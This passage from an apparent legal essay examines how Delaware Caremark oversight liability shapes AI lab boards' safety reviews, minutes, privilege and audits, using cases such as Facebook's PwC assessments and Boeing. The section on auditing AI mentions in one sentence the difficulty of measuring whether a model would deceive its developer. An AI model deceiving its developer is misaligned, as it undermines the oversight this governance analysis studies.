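Detailed minutes can also hurt directors. The Clovis board's own papers showed how management had calculated the misleading response rate, which helped the shareholders argue that the directors knew about it. A lawyer drafting a lab's minutes might therefore be tempted to record every promised repair but omit the questions nobody could answer, even though a director would most need to see those questions at the next meeting.

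Whether lawsuits reward checking or record-keeping matters more as companies use AI to detect their own problems. In *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the law professor Pierluigi Matera argues that AI leaves the legal standard unchanged but affects how directors prove their good faith. Useful evidence would include minutes of real discussions, documented validation of the monitoring system and regular reviews of its performance. Matera warns that a fall in the number of alerts can be as worrying as a rise, because the system may have stopped detecting problems. Directors who compared a lab's alerts with whistleblowers' complaints and regulators' inquiries would both check the system and build a legal defence.

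### Four boards with the same flaw

Suppose four labs have each promised, in their published safety frameworks, to block requests for help with cyberattacks. At all four, the filter fails when users write in Portuguese, but each board handles safety differently.

| Board | What the directors did | What a shareholder would argue after an attack | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reports | Never put safety on the agenda | They made no effort to have a reporting system | The claim probably survives if the court treats AI safety as mission-critical |
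| Management reports | Read and discussed quarterly reports that the filter worked | They should have tested what they heard | Dismissal |
| Outside review, acted on | Hired a firm that found the flaw, and had it repaired within a week | The repair came too late | Dismissal, and an attack is less likely in the first place |
| Outside review, ignored | Received the same finding and put off the repair until after a launch | They knew the lab was breaking its framework and chose to wait | The claim probably survives, with strong evidence of bad faith |

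A board that looks for problems and fixes what it finds is safest in court, because it can show that it did both. TransUnion's directors, for example, benefited from acting almost immediately on their outside lawyers' advice. But a board that only receives regular management reports is nearly as safe, because directors who never learned of a flaw cannot have consciously ignored it.

Commissioning a review can increase directors' legal exposure if they then fail to act on it, as happened at AmerisourceBergen. A board that ignores its review may be worse off than one that never discussed safety, because directors who never discussed it can argue that they were merely careless.

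Directors' interests can differ from the company's. Suppose the flaw has a one in ten chance of causing a $500 million loss, for an expected loss of $50 million. A $2 million review with an even chance of finding the flaw would save the lab $25 million on average, so it is clearly worth buying. But the directors would probably owe nothing after an attack if they had relied honestly on management's reports, so the review barely reduces their own legal risk. It also adds a risk that their colleagues will refuse to act on the findings.

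Most directors care about more than their own liability, and many would pay for the review out of concern for the company, their reputations or the people a model might harm. But the threat of a derivative suit adds little to those motives until they receive a warning.

An independent check can help directors in court after they have received a warning. B. Riley's directors, who hired law firms to investigate, won dismissal, while eXp's directors, who chose an internal inquiry, did not. A lab's board therefore has a good legal reason to bring in an independent investigator when it receives a specific allegation about the lab's filter. It has much less reason to do so when it receives only good news, unless it is avoiding a review because it expects bad news.

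### When lawyers run the review

A lab can have a law firm run the review so that legal privilege keeps the findings confidential. Evaluators may speak more freely if they do not expect to be quoted in a lawsuit. Privilege covers communications made for legal advice, but not the underlying facts, so a lawyer's request to see the filter's logs does not make them privileged.

This secrecy can weaken the directors' defence, because they usually cannot cite the review while withholding it. If the lab blacks out the privileged parts of its minutes, the judge cannot see what the directors asked or decided. Courts can also order disclosure. In 2014 the Delaware Supreme Court ordered Wal-Mart to give a shareholder privileged documents about its handling of bribery allegations in Mexico, because the shareholder had shown good cause.

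Some reviews exist mainly to reassure. An executive might ask a firm whether the lab has a written procedure for testing its filters. The firm, hoping for more work, confirms that it does, but nobody tests whether the filters work on, for example, a request in Portuguese. Or the lawyers might report orally, so that the minutes record only that the directors received advice. Directors could probably still rely on the answer if they did not realise how narrow the question was, but they would risk a finding of bad faith if they had agreed to a narrow question in order to learn less.

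Facebook's experience shows how much an outside review can miss. A 2012 settlement with the FTC required the company to commission outside assessments of its privacy programme every two years. In 2017 PwC, the accounting firm Facebook had hired, reported that the company's privacy controls had worked effectively over the previous two years. During that period, in December 2015, Facebook had learned that Cambridge Analytica held its users' data. Meta's directors later pointed to the outside consultants the company had hired to ensure it met the FTC's requirements, according to Benzinga's *Meta Shareholders Sue Mark Zuckerberg, Peter Thiel for $8 Billion*, but the shareholders' lawsuit still reached trial.

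### Whether the threat of a suit changes companies

Scholars have long disagreed about whether legal pressure improves companies' behaviour or only its appearance. Kimberly Krawiec, a law professor, argued in 2003 that compliance programmes may be largely cosmetic. A judge can easily see whether a company has a code of conduct, a training course and a hotline, but can't easily tell whether they prevent wrongdoing, so companies have reason to buy whatever is cheap and visible. Donald Langevoort, another law professor, has warned that heavy monitoring can signal distrust and weaken employees' own commitment to the rules. At an AI lab, evaluators who thought lawyers would read every message might stop writing down half-formed worries.

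Others expect these lawsuits to leave boards better informed. Arlen (2023), in *Evolution of Director Oversight Duties and Liability under Caremark*, argues for using directors' duty to acquire information to serve the public interest. Managers who profit from misconduct have a strong reason to hide it from the board. Directors who know the company is breaking the law cannot lawfully let it continue, so requiring them to ask can stop a violation. Shapira expects the newer cases to improve the flow of information inside companies and leave better paper trails, which would also help outsiders hold companies to account.

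Both sides could be right about different kinds of record. Krawiec's criticism applies most strongly to committees and meeting schedules, which a lab can set up without learning anything. Shapira's hopes depend on records that are harder to fake, such as a figure that the board compares with the previous quarter's, or a promised repair with a date and a named person.

The research on court rulings favours the sceptics. Shiman (2025), in *Oversizing Caremark*, examined all the Delaware oversight cases since the doctrine began and found that courts appear to demand better compliance but rarely impose liability. Shiman calls the supposed revolution "more rhetoric than reality". He repeated the argument in a September 2026 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, which opens with the Meta trial. But Shiman acknowledges that the perceived demand has changed what boards do. Directors may react to a frightening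 ruling or a memo from their lawyers even if the chance of liability is tiny.

Court rulings cannot show whether companies became safer. Less than two years after a series of rulings against directors, Securities Law Blog's *Caremark Is Alive And Well* reported that boards had responded with written oversight systems and that dismissals of oversight suits had risen sharply as a result. This is a practitioner's impression. Even if dismissals did rise, the cause could be better supervision, better paperwork or judges becoming less receptive to such claims.

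Earlier changes in state law offer a better test of whether the threat of derivative suits matters. Between 1989 and 2005, 23 states, not including Delaware, began requiring shareholders to ask the board before every derivative suit, which made these suits much harder to bring. Economists compared companies in those states with companies elsewhere, before and after each change. Chen Lin, Sibo Liu and Gustavo Manso found that companies invested more in research and development after the threat receded. Ian Appel found that they adopted more provisions that protect managers from shareholders. These findings suggest that companies respond to the threat of a suit, but neither study measured whether directors learned more about danger. The finding about research also complicates the case for stronger liability for labs, because it implies that suits may discourage useful experiments as well as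 reckless ones.

Boeing is the most detailed before-and-after example, though it is only one company. The reforms after the two crashes clearly improved the directors' position in court, but a plane still left the factory with bolts missing, and false certifications did not become rarer. Perhaps there would have been more accidents without the reforms. The lawsuit's effect is also hard to isolate, because Boeing was answering to prosecutors and the FAA at the same time and losing experienced workers because of the pandemic. To learn whether oversight suits improve safety, a researcher would have to compare many similar companies that faced different legal risks, and count accidents and violations as well as board committees.

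### How the law could favour verification

Mandatory audits would make checking independent of directors' incentives. From 2028, Illinois will require audits of a lab's compliance with its framework. Facebook's experience with PwC suggests that the choice of auditor matters as much as the requirement. When the FTC settled with Facebook again in 2019, it required an assessor whom it could approve or remove. The assessor had to do its own testing instead of relying mainly on management's statements, and report quarterly to a new privacy committee of the board.

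An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports this approach. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported levels just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo and three colleagues ran a trial with the state's regulator in 473 factories. For a randomly chosen group, the regulator assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited then cut their pollution.

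AI would be harder to audit. There are agreed ways to measure smoke from a chimney, but experts still disagree about how to measure whether a model would deceive its developer. Few organisations can test frontier models, so a regulator would have few auditors to assign. Audits would also delay some releases and expose trade secrets to more people, and they could be expensive. Meta's directors said the company had spent over $8 billion on its privacy programme after the FTC settlement, according to Bloomberg Law, though most of that would have gone on the programme rather than on assessing it. A sensible first step would be to audit facts that are easy to check, such as whether a filter runs on every product and whether staff finished the tests that management describes.

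A second approach would protect directors from liability if they commissioned an independent review and acted on it. Delaware's 2025 rules similarly protect conflicted deals approved by people without a stake in them. Under a long-standing US Environmental Protection Agency policy, a company can avoid much of the fine for a violation if it finds the problem through its own audit, reports it within 21 days and corrects it, generally within 60 days. A lab's directors might earn protection by having each serious finding fixed or publicly explained by a set deadline.

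However, Delaware already gives directors who rely honestly on management's reports almost all the protection it can. A promise of legal protection would attract them only if the law first took some of that away, for example by denying the benefit of section 141(e) and exculpation to boards that approve a major release based on safety claims that no independent reviewer has examined. That would change behaviour, but capable people might refuse to join lab boards, insurance would cost more, and labs could reincorporate in Texas. A lab might also choose the most lenient reviewer, as Facebook's critics could say it did, so lawmakers would need rules on who may conduct the reviews.

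A third option is to make the findings of reviews confidential even when no lawyer is involved. This would remove the fear that a review will be used as evidence in court, but it would also protect the board that read about its broken filter and did nothing. A narrower rule could withdraw confidentiality if the directors failed to respond within, say, 30 days. The opposite reform would let shareholders inspect outside safety reviews, which would expose inaction but make some boards less willing to order a review.

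*Splitting Caremark's Atom* argues that Delaware's single oversight duty neither protects investors well nor does much to help enforce public law, and proposes a separate duty for each purpose. If the duty to protect investors no longer required a violation of law, it could apply to an AI lab's board that ignored a lawful but ruinous danger. Judges would then have to decide how much attention the danger deserved, which is the kind of second-guessing that the court in *Citigroup* tried to prevent.

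Insurers pay most settlements, so they could act without new legislation. They could charge less, or offer more cover, to labs whose boards have safety claims independently tested. But Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people across the industry for their book *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010) and found that insurers did little to monitor the companies they covered. An insurer would also need to know which tests were worth paying for, and would have to ask the same small group of evaluators that the labs use.
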